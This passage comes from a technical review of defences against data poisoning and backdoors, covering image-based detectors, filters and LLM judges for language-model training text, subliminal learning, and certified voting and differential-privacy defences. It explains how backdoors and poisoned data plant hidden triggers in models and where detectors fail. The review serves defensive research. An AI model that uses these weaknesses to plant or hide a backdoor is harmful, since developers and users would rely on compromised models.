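If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, the isolated 1% can contain at most a tenth of the poisoned samples. But the model learns the same link between trigger and class from all of them, so unlearning that link on a few can counteract the rest. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even when half the data was poisoned. The method needs no clean reference samples, but it produces a repaired model, not a clean dataset.

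Li and colleagues tested ten attacks and concluded that their models were about as accurate as models trained on clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger later got worse results. With a standard network on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average accuracy from 93.7% to 88.5%, and one of six attacks still succeeded 56% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and one attack succeeded almost every time. Even these results may overstate how well the method works, because Zhao and Wressnegger tried six loss thresholds for each attack and kept the best, which a developer who did not know the attack could not do. The method added less than 10% to the training time on both datasets.

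### Disrupting what the model would normally learn

Anti-Backdoor Learning still relies on a difference between poisoned and clean samples that arises in ordinary training, and an attacker may be able to reduce that difference. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should create the difference themselves. The defender can train on the suspect data in any way, even one that wouldn't produce a good model.

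Confusion training needs a small set of clean samples, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The software gives these samples random labels and trains a model on them together with the suspect dataset. It gives the mislabelled samples a large weight and the suspect ones a small weight, so the random labels dominate. A picture of a dog might have the label "truck" in one batch and "frog" in the next, which prevents the model from learning what dogs look like. But because none of the clean samples contains the trigger, the model can still learn to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

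The resulting model gets most clean samples wrong but still gives most poisoned samples the label they have in the dataset. The developer flags the samples for which the model's prediction matches the label. With ten classes, a model that guessed at random would match about one clean label in ten, so a match alone does not prove that a sample is poisoned.

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 14 attacks on four datasets, three of images and one of malicious software, and found that it outperformed 14 other defences. They point out that a developer can clean a dataset with a small model and then train any other model on what remains. This could be useful for large models, where repeating the main training run is expensive.

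Independent tests are less favourable. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, confusion training missed all the poison in at least one attack. The method could also fail if some of the clean samples contained the trigger, because the random labels would then disrupt the link that the method needs to preserve. To avoid this, the researchers suggest that developers take and label their own photographs, or use Meta-Sift to select clean samples from the suspect data.

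### HARVEY: training a model to specialise in the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, does not need clean samples. Several earlier methods trained a model on data that was probably clean and used it to recognise other clean samples. HARVEY instead uses a model that has learned the backdoor to recognise poisoned samples, because a backdoor is easier to learn than the normal task. The idea was not entirely new, since *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) had already described unlearning clean samples to make a backdoored model better at separating clean samples from poisoned ones.

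HARVEY does not use ordinary loss to separate the samples. It uses a score that depends on *p*, the probability that the model gives to a sample's label:

score = C × (1 − p)

This score always lies between 0 and a fixed constant, C, and the midpoint corresponds to a probability of 50%. Ordinary loss has no upper limit, so the best threshold for separating the samples varies from one attack to another. When the researchers used ordinary loss instead, the software discarded too many clean images and accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%.

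The procedure has four stages:

1. The software trains a model on the whole dataset for 20 passes. It treats the half of the samples with the lowest scores as suspect and the other half as benign.
2. It starts a new model and repeats a cycle 20 times. In each cycle, it trains the model on suspect samples and then makes it unlearn the supposedly benign ones. It divides the whole dataset again at the midpoint of the score, and the most suspicious half of the new suspects becomes the main training material for the next cycle. A few samples from every class remain in that material so that the model does not ignore any class.
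3. By the end, the model is so biased towards the attacker's chosen class that it also gives low scores to clean samples of that class. The software therefore scores the remaining suspects with the model from the first cycle, which still recognises some normal features, and returns those with high scores to the clean data.
4. It discards the other suspects and trains the final model normally.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and nearly all of them are in the first suspect half. About 20% of that half is then poisoned, twice the share in the full dataset. A model trained on that half learns the backdoor more strongly relative to everything else, which makes the next division more accurate. When the process omitted unlearning, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 81% and 88%.

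Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. Five of the attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset. The sixth used correct labels and poisoned half the images in the attacker's chosen class, or all of them on Tiny ImageNet. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's figures for how much of the poison HARVEY found and how many of the removed images were poisoned. The accuracy figures are averages, and where the researchers tested two networks, the figures are for the larger one.

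| Dataset | Lowest true positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Accuracy without defence / with HARVEY | Highest attack success rate with HARVEY | Hours for ordinary training / HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | About 11% | 93.7% / 93.6% | 1.8% | 0.52 / 0.95 |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | About 5% | 97.3% / 96.6% | 0.9% | 0.42 / 0.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | About 1.3% | 57.0% / 57.1% | 0.5% | 3.19 / 5.68 |

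In the worst case on CIFAR-10, half the images that HARVEY removed were clean. That cost little accuracy because about 40,000 clean images remained.

HARVEY took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. The paper's text describes it as slightly faster than Anti-Backdoor Learning, but the paper's timings show it was slower. Using HARVEY as a precaution on a dataset that contained no poison made models 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training did.

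The evidence is strong for these six attacks, but all of them plant backdoors that are easy to learn. They exclude the attacks that slowed learning in Li and colleagues' experiments and those designed to defeat outlier filters. Zhao and Wressnegger tested one adaptive attacker, who added harmless decoy images that were also easy to learn. The attack succeeded at most 2.6% of the time, although accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. At a poison rate of 20%, HARVEY still blocked the four backdoors tested, with accuracy between 90% and 92%.

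### RPP: testing whether a prediction survives noise

Most of these tests used datasets with classes of similar size. Real data is often less even. For example, healthy patients in a medical dataset may outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *RPP* that uneven classes make attacks easier. A model trained on such data already tends to choose the largest class, so an attacker who wants inputs misclassified as that class needs fewer poisoned samples. In very uneven data, backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time with 0.3% of the samples poisoned.

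Uneven class sizes also weaken many detectors, because statistics for a class with only 50 samples are unreliable. Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) avoids class statistics and tests each sample separately. It relies on the fact that a small amount of random noise rarely stops a trigger from working, but often makes a model less sure about a normal image.

The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. The software then adds noise to an image three times, finds the largest change in any class's probability each time, and averages the three changes to get the image's score. If a clean image's probability of being a dog drops from 90% to 40%, 55% and 70%, and no other class changes more, its score is 0.35. A poisoned image whose probabilities change by one or two percentage points scores no more than 0.02.

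The software scores 100 verified clean images, takes the sixth-lowest score as the threshold, and flags every training image at or below that threshold as suspicious. The threshold changes with the model. On one dataset of house numbers, it was about 0.5 when the classes were equal in size and about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

Lin and colleagues compared RPP with 12 other detectors on ten attacks, each of which succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence. In the CIFAR-10 version with a size ratio of 100, one class kept its 5,000 images and the other nine had 50 each. The table gives the true and false positive rates, in that order, averaged over the ten attacks. IBD-PSC, one of the strongest older detectors, scales the model's parameters and tests whether the predictions stay the same.

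| Detector | Equal classes | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 61% / 5% | 21% / 3% | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0.4% |
| Confusion training | 83% / 10% | 75% / 13% | 4% / 6% | 0% / 3% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% / 10% | 87% / 13% | 63% / 19% | 43% / 24% |
| RPP | 95% / 9% | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% | 59% / 13% |

The comparison puts Anti-Backdoor Learning at a disadvantage because the method is designed to isolate only a small part of the poison. The researchers explain that in confusion training, the model tends to assign everything to the largest class, so clean images of that class also agree with their labels. RPP's advantage is modest when the classes are equal in size and much clearer when they are not, but it still misses about two fifths of the poison at an imbalance ratio of 200.

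RPP's false positives are also a problem. At a ratio of 100, its false positive rate is 13%, so it discards about 700 of the roughly 5,400 clean images, and a class with only 50 images can't lose many. The comparison does not show the accuracy of a model trained on the remaining images. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with naturally uneven classes, RPP found between 75% and 87% of the poison, with false positive rates between 11% and 24%.

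RPP takes relatively little computing time. On a fast graphics processor, training the preliminary model on the full CIFAR-10 took less than ten minutes. Scoring took 0.016 seconds per image, or about 14 minutes for all 50,000. RPP works less well if the preliminary model has not fully learned the backdoor. With classes of equal size, stopping training after 20 passes through the data instead of 100 reduced the true positive rate against a simple attack from 98.5% to 88%.

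### What RPP's guarantees establish

RPP has two mathematical guarantees, the first of which limits false positives. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the 100 verified ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 101 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 6 in 101 chance, or just under 6%, of falling at or below the sixth-lowest verified score.

This argument is sound, and when Lin and colleagues tested it on clean images they had set aside, the rate stayed below 6%. On the suspect training data, however, it averaged 9% even with equal classes, and it reached 37% in one experiment with uneven classes. The likely reason is that the preliminary model was trained on the suspect images but not the verified ones. Its predictions may then be more confident on the suspect images, which makes their probabilities more stable and their scores lower. In that case the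 two sets do not come from the same distribution and the limit does not apply.

The second guarantee says that RPP will detect a poisoned sample if its trigger is large enough. The condition is

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the trigger, measured by how much it changes the pixels, and σ is the strength of the noise. The model gives the attacker's class a probability of p when the trigger is present, and q is an upper limit on the chance that it chooses that class for a noisy image without the trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the sample's score, which in practice is RPP's threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If p is 0.99, ζ is 0.09, q is 0.10 and σ is 1, the trigger has to be at least 2.56 in size.

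This guarantee has two problems. A defender has to know the trigger to check the condition, and could then simply search for it. The proof also appears to establish the converse of what the guarantee requires. It shows that a poisoned sample with a low score must have a large trigger, but the guarantee requires that a large trigger always produce a low score. RPP could therefore still miss some samples with large triggers.

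The case for RPP therefore rests on its measured detection rates. Across four datasets, it detected 84.5% to 100% of poisoned samples with simple triggers of at least moderate size. In two tests with adaptive attackers, it found at least 90% of poisoned samples when the classes were the same size, but only 47% and 60% at a class-size ratio of 200.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in whether they need verified clean samples.

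| Method | What the defender needs | Computing cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on Negative Impact | Correctly labelled samples for measuring accuracy | About one training run per sample | Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged; large datasets |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | A suitable loss threshold; no clean samples | Slightly more than one training run | Backdoors that a model learns slowly; uneven classes; loss of accuracy |
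| Confusion training | 250 to 2,000 clean samples for CIFAR-10 | At least one additional training run | Some clean-label attacks; very uneven classes |
| HARVEY | No clean samples; poison that is easier to learn than clean data | About 1.8 times ordinary training | Untested on slowly learned backdoors and very uneven classes |
| RPP | About 100 clean samples similar to the training data | One preliminary training run, plus a few predictions per sample | Very uneven classes; many false positives |

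RPP can probably tolerate a few poisoned images in its reference set. Poisoned images have low scores, so up to five among the 100 would still leave a clean image in sixth place, although they would make the threshold stricter. With six or more, the threshold would probably be a poisoned image's score, and much of the poison would go undetected. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot contaminate this set.

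### How far the results apply to large models

We can learn little about language models from these experiments. Nearly all of them used images, and the largest dataset in HARVEY's tests had 100,000 images. Poison rates were mostly between 0.3% and 10%, far higher than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Even at its theoretical false positive rate of 6%, RPP would discard millions of clean documents from Souly and colleagues' largest training set.

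The signals may not carry over to language models either. Anti-Backdoor Learning and HARVEY compare how well a model has learned each sample after many passes, but developers usually train language models on most of their text only once or a few times. Confusion training randomises class labels, which pretraining text does not have. A developer could instead measure how well the model predicts each document, but copied licence terms and website menus are also very easy to learn. RPP makes small random changes to pixel values, but words cannot be changed by small amounts. A developer could add noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, but the image results do not show whether a text trigger would survive it better than ordinary text does.

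Cost is a more manageable problem. Spending 1.8 times as much on a large training run would be hard to justify, but a developer could clean the data with a smaller model, as Qi and colleagues suggest. Souly and colleagues' poison worked at every model size they tested, so a small model might well learn the same poison as a large one. However, the small model would still have to process the whole dataset, and some backdoors may work only in larger models.

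Fine-tuning resembles the image experiments more closely. The datasets are small enough for a developer to make several passes through them, and each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, which can serve as a label. Poison could also make up a much larger share of the data, as it did in most of the tests.

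## Screening the training text of language models

Most of the detectors described so far compare images labelled from a fixed set. Pretraining text has no labels, there is far more of it, and a document can be harmful because of what it means, which software cannot easily measure. Developers filter this text mainly to remove junk. Researchers have also tried looking for unusual words, removing text that a model predicts badly, and having a second language model read the data.

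### Why text is harder to screen

Language models train on more text than people could examine, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Carefully reviewing a few well-known sources would cover little of it. Wikipedia, for example, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the Dolma dataset, while about 97% come from Common Crawl, the public web archive.

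Without labels, a detector also can't compare a sample with others that have the same label. It can compare a picture labelled "bird" with other pictures of birds, but a web page about birds has no label to check.

Poison in text can also be more abstract. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes fixed triggers from conceptual ones. A fixed trigger is a particular string of characters, such as a rare word, which software can search for. A conceptual trigger is anything that fits a description, such as a certain sentence structure, so two texts that contain it may have no unusual words in common. The planted behaviour can be conceptual too. A poisoned model might learn to insert one specific word, or to be insulting, which it can do in many ways.

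The Alan Turing Institute notes that developers often struggle to distinguish poisoned data from legitimate but unusual data. A one-sided product review, for example, could be part of an attack, an advertisement or somebody's honest opinion.

### What ordinary filters remove

Developers usually run web pages through a fixed sequence of filters before pretraining. Software typically extracts the main text from each page, then identifies its language, applies simple quality rules and removes near-duplicates (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). Some developers add a classifier that scores quality.

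The filters for Dolma 3, for example, block certain web addresses and reject documents that are the wrong length or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. They then keep a document only if a small model gives it a probability above 65% of being in English and it contains at least two very common English words. Finally, a classifier scores the document's quality, and the minimum score depends on its topic. None of these rules is designed to detect poison, although a document full of random characters would probably fail several of them.

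Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, offers some protection. If an attacker published one document 250 times, deduplication would leave a single copy, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100 documents. Deduplication does not help when the poisoned documents differ enough in wording. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, adding a duplicate filter did not change how much of the poison survived.

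The other filters in that simulation removed more than nine in ten of the poisoned pages, but they also removed more than nine in ten similar pages that contained only ordinary text. They mostly rejected pages because of their type, and the poison had little effect.

Filters for computer code have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues examined code from the Poison Fountain protest project and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. They then ran the code through a public set of filters developed for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code. These filters check licences, syntax, structure and duplication, but not whether a program works. Checking that would require running the code or reading it closely, which takes much more effort.

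Some of the protesters' material has already reached training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three of these sources in Common Crawl. In FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, they also found one page from a program designed to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A single page is very unlikely to change a model, but this one had passed all of FineWeb's filters.

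Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and this could also remove poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. This is unsurprising, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the original.

### Counting words and measuring loss

A developer can also compare a suspect dataset with a reference dataset that is probably clean. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in the reference data. If a word never occurs in the reference data, the filter uses a count of one to avoid dividing by zero. If "the" occurs 50,000 times in the suspect data and 48,000 times in the reference data, its ratio is 1.04. An invented trigger word that occurs 250 times in the suspect data and never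 in the reference data has a ratio of 250, so the filter flags every sample that contains it.

This filter caught all the poisoned samples in a published backdoor dataset with an invented trigger word, and it flagged no clean ones. It caught none of the poisoned samples in a second dataset, whose examples looked innocuous.

Other filters use a language model's loss, which is high for text that the model predicts badly. The software calculates the loss on each token and averages it over the sample. Perplexity, the measure in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, is this average on a different scale.

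In 2023, Wan and co-authors suggested removing the samples with the highest loss during fine-tuning. They reasoned that a model learns its ordinary task faster than it learns the poison, so poisoned samples should have a higher loss. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested this in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 samples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned samples, which is no better than discarding half the data at random. Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the method failed because the poisoned answers were already easy for the model to produce.

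Anti-Backdoor Learning, the image defence that isolates the samples a model learns fastest, relies on the opposite assumption, that poison has a low loss. This also held for text in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where the poisoned examples had a lower loss than the clean ones, so a filter for high loss found very few of them. A filter for low loss might have done better there, but it would have removed only about 52% of the poison in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment. A developer who does not know what kind of attack to expect cannot reliably choose between the two filters.

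### A second language model as judge

A language model can judge whether each sample looks malicious. In principle, it can recognise harmful meaning that a word count would miss. Draganov and colleagues tested a judge that first read 1,000 samples and listed suspicious themes, then checked every sample against the list. It caught all the poison in the backdoor dataset with the invented trigger word. A judge given a description of the attack also caught all the poison in the innocuous-looking dataset on which the word counts had failed. In another test, a judge given the attacker's code removed all 1,035 examples with hidden messages and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

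These are good results, but a developer rarely has a description of the attack, let alone the attacker's code. Without that information, detection depends heavily on the judging model and its instructions.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a form of shared training in which several participants write answers to mathematics or programming problems, exchange them, and train their own models on the combined answers. An automatic check rewards answers that have the right format and reach the right result, so a dishonest participant can put harmful material in the working of a correct answer and still earn the reward. The researchers added a judge that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it classifies the answer as malicious.

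The table shows how often four versions of the judge accepted poisoned and honest answers to mathematics problems. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Accepted poisoned answers with irrelevant text | Accepted poisoned answers with false arithmetic | Accepted honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, with reasoning | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion, with reasoning | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
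| 14 billion, without reasoning | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 32 billion, with reasoning | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the 14-billion-parameter judge much better at finding poison. It missed almost 86% of the answers with irrelevant text when it judged them immediately, and 3.75% when it reasoned first. But reasoning also made it reject a quarter of the honest answers, up from 5%. The largest judge accepted nearly all the honest answers but missed more than a third of those with irrelevant text. Blagoev and colleagues think it concentrated on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant text. The figures for poisoned answers come from only 100 examples of each kind, judged four times each.

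The judge was more useful in training than one might expect from these acceptance rates. It completely prevented the honest participants' models from learning to add the irrelevant text. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds of training, but then the models unlearned it. The judge could not stop an attack that made answers needlessly long, because those answers were still correct. The researchers did not test an adaptive attacker, and they warn that a jailbreak might fool the judge.

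Language models can also check data other than text. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) used them to check movement data from phones and smartwatches. Each recording had a label such as "walking" or "sitting", and a simulated attacker had replaced correct labels with false ones. The software put the sensor readings into a written prompt, with instructions for the model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label fitted the data and suggest a correction if it didn't.

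The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, which newer models have since overtaken. Given no examples, GPT-4 detected all 14 label swaps between similar activities in one dataset, Gemini missed one and GPT-3.5 missed three. When the prompt included three examples of each activity, all three models detected and corrected every false label in all three datasets. The older methods in the comparison had trained on 40,915 samples per activity.

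The perfect detection scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mithsara and colleagues gave the models only poisoned samples. A model that called every sample poisoned would also have scored 100%, and the experiment could not measure a false positive rate. The corrections are better evidence, because a model that chose at random among the other five activities would be right only about one time in five. The experiment tested whether a model can spot a wrong label, which human annotators also do fairly well, but it does not show that a model can find poison in unlabelled text.

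### Where a judge is practical

A judge is easier to use on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. Draganov and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 7.8% of the samples in a clean dataset when it had no description of an attack. At that rate, a developer would lose about 4,000 of the 52,000 examples in a fine-tuning set, which may be acceptable. If the pretraining data for Souly and colleagues' largest model consists of about 155 million documents, the judge would wrongly flag about 12 million of them.

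The computation required is another obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes a model about a third as much computation as training on it. If a judge with 14 billion parameters read all the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model, which had 13 billion, it would use more than a third as much computation as the training itself, and more still if it wrote out its reasoning. A developer could first run a filter that needs less computation and give the judge only the doubtful documents, but the judge would then miss any poison that the filter classified as normal.

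Even on fine-tuning data, a judge can miss poisoned examples that resemble ordinary ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a judge on examples from outside contributors, and in most configurations these methods found none of the poisoned examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A sample can influence a model without having any suspicious meaning for a judge to find. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning.

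*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continued lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, so a reviewer who checked every remaining list would have seen nothing else. A "student" model trained on those lists still became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

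The effect depended on how closely the two models were related. According to Draganov and colleagues, it almost disappeared when a model from the Qwen family trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One possible explanation is that models with the same starting parameters form similar accidental associations, for example between certain numbers and cats. Training a student to imitate the teacher's numbers would then also strengthen its preference for cats. A student that started from different parameters would not have the same associations.

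Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile even between copies of the same model. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, but not when they adjusted all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions the model received before each question. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

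This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to poison a model, although the evidence is incomplete. Cloud and co-authors consistently found the effect in several OpenAI models, but Nief and colleagues could study its cause only in openly available models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

A similar attack on fine-tuning data does not require the models to be related. Draganov and colleagues tested ten data-level defences and a random-deletion baseline against it. None reliably removed the poison, even though one of the defences was a judge with a full description of the attack.

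### Reading samples one at a time

A judge or human reviewer who reads samples one at a time can use only the information in each sample. Suppose honest answers use a certain phrase 50% of the time, poisoned answers use it 52% of the time, and the two kinds differ in no other way. With equal numbers of both, a reviewer who classified each answer by whether it contained the phrase would be right only 51% of the time, and reading more carefully would not improve that.

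The difference is much clearer in the dataset as a whole. Among 10,000 clean answers, the phrase would normally appear about 5,000 times, give or take 50. If it appeared 5,200 times, the developer would have good reason to suspect that something had influenced the answers. But the developer would need comparable clean data and would have to think of counting that phrase, out of countless possible features. An unusual count would also not prove an attack, since a new supplier might write differently.

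Comparing whole datasets is therefore not a complete solution. The word-count filter, which makes this kind of comparison, was one of the defences that failed in Draganov and colleagues' tests. At least half the examples in those tests were poisoned, so the results do not show that such a subtle attack would work if an attacker controlled only a small part of the data. The researchers thought the samples looked harmless, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

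Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model. If one supplier's data differed from the rest, provenance records would let the developer reject all of that supplier's data without knowing which samples were responsible, though this would also discard any honest work in the same batch.

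## What can be guaranteed and what cannot be detected

A developer who cannot identify the poisoned samples can still use a certified defence to limit how much they change the model. RPP's guarantees were about whether a detector would flag a sample, but most certified defences give guarantees about the trained model's answers. The proof covers every attack up to a stated size, including ones nobody has thought of, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by studying the defence. The drawbacks are that the stated size is usually small and the model is often less accurate.

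### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a certified defence that works with ordinary neural networks:

1. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the sample itself, so an attacker who adds or removes samples cannot move the others to different parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random settings, so that the same data always produces the same model.
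3. Each model votes on a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule decides ties.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other answers. An inserted sample goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. In the worst case, each poisoned sample turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. After seven, "cat" still leads by 23 to 21. An eighth makes it 22 to 22, and the tie rule decides. Seven inserted samples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The general formula is

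guaranteed number of changes = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for its closest rival, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Deleting a clean sample counts as one change, like inserting a poisoned one. Altering a sample counts as two, because the original disappears from one part and the new version may appear in another. A guarantee against seven insertions therefore covers only three alterations.

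The developer does not need clean data to use this formula. If the dataset already contains seven poisoned samples, removing them would be seven changes, which the formula shows cannot alter the answer. The models trained on the poisoned data therefore give the same answer to this picture as models trained on the clean data would have given. That answer may still be wrong, because the vote does not protect against ordinary mistakes.

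### What the vote costs

More models allow a larger guarantee, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still correct and guaranteed for half the test images.

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
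|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On handwritten digits, the method works well because a model can learn a lot from 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, it tolerates at most nine changes among the 50,000 training images, and only for half the test images. The vote was right 70% of the time, whereas ordinary networks in the detection experiments were right about 93% of the time. The comparison is rough because those networks had a different design, but the loss of accuracy is clearly large. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half the test images even without an attack.

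Tolerating 250 inserted samples, the number of documents that succeeded in Souly and colleagues' experiments, requires a lead of about 500 votes. That takes at least 500 models, and if there were only 500, they would have to agree almost unanimously. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in those experiments into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens per part. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each part could train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. Five hundred models of that size would be a poor substitute for one large language model.

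The proof assumes the worst case, however, in which one poisoned sample is enough to control a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few. Suppose the developer trains only ten models of 1.3 billion parameters each, a size within the range of those experiments. If all ten would normally agree, the attacker has to corrupt at least five of them, which would probably take more than 500 documents. The formal guarantee would cover no more than five insertions, but the attacker would need at least twice as many documents as without the defence. This estimate assumes that each of the ten models takes the same number of documents to corrupt, which nobody has tested.

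Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models learn from all the unlabelled images, and the method divides only the labels among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, it tolerated 392 changed labels for half the test images, and the vote was 89% accurate. This is a much better result, but it offers no guarantee against clean-label poisoning, where the attacker changes the image. The method protects best against changed labels, which human annotators are already fairly good at finding.

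*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poison that any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual models learn from as few samples as possible. The best way to improve the guarantee would then be to find models that need less data, so that the developer could divide the same dataset into more parts.

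### Voting on generated text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model produces a sequence of tokens, and each token affects the ones that follow. If an attacker can change the third token of an answer, a guarantee for the tenth that assumes the first nine are unchanged no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted voting to this problem in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

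A defence can offer two guarantees, stability and validity. Stability means that poisoning up to a certain size cannot change any token in the model's output. This is stricter than most users need, since an answer that begins with "To clean" may be as good as one that begins with "You should clean". Validity means that the poison cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

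Validity can hold against far more poison than stability. Suppose 50 models vote on what to mix with bleach, with 24 votes for "water", 22 for "soap" and 4 for "ammonia". Two poisoned samples are enough to put "soap" ahead. Putting "ammonia" ahead takes 14, because the attacker has to take votes from both leading answers, and 13 would only produce a tie at 17 votes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this minimum for any chosen token, and they extend it to phrases and multi-turn conversations.

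In a test where a language model operated other software, researchers could guarantee the validity of its commands when an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another test, they certified more than 90% of cases against nine changes to the data, for outputs of 20 tokens or more. Stability was harder to guarantee, and for models trained on human preferences the guarantee covered eight tokens, or about half a sentence. Models trained on example answers were much more stable than these.

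Voting helped in practice too. It reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from between 40% and 48% to below 6%.

The method needs the most extra computation when people use the system, because every model has to run for every token. Ghitu and Wicker reduced this computation by fine-tuning only part of each model, but the guarantees became weaker. The method covers only the data that the developer divides. If all the voting models start from the same pretrained model, which already has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

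### Limiting how much any sample can matter

Differential privacy offers a guarantee without training many models. Researchers developed it to prevent a model from revealing any one person's data. The training program adds random noise, so that one sample more or less hardly affects which model comes out. A training method has ε-differential privacy if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one sample, and for any set *S* of possible models:

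P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*)

The smaller ε is, the less one sample can matter. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed how this limits an attacker. One poisoned sample can raise the probability of getting a model that does what the attacker wants by a factor of at most e^ε. Each further sample can multiply that probability by at most e^ε again, so the limit for *m* poisoned samples is e^(mε).

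If ε is 0.1, ten poisoned samples can multiply the probability by at most e¹, or about 2.7. If clean data would produce a bad model once in 1,000 training runs, they could raise this to at most 2.7 times in 1,000. For 250 samples, the maximum factor is e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, which guarantees nothing because it puts the bound far above 100%. In this example, the bound first exceeds 100% at 70 samples.

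A developer could choose a smaller ε. At 0.01, 250 samples could multiply the probability by at most 12, so the chance of a bad model would stay below 1.3%. However, a smaller ε requires more noise, so the model also learns less from the genuine data.

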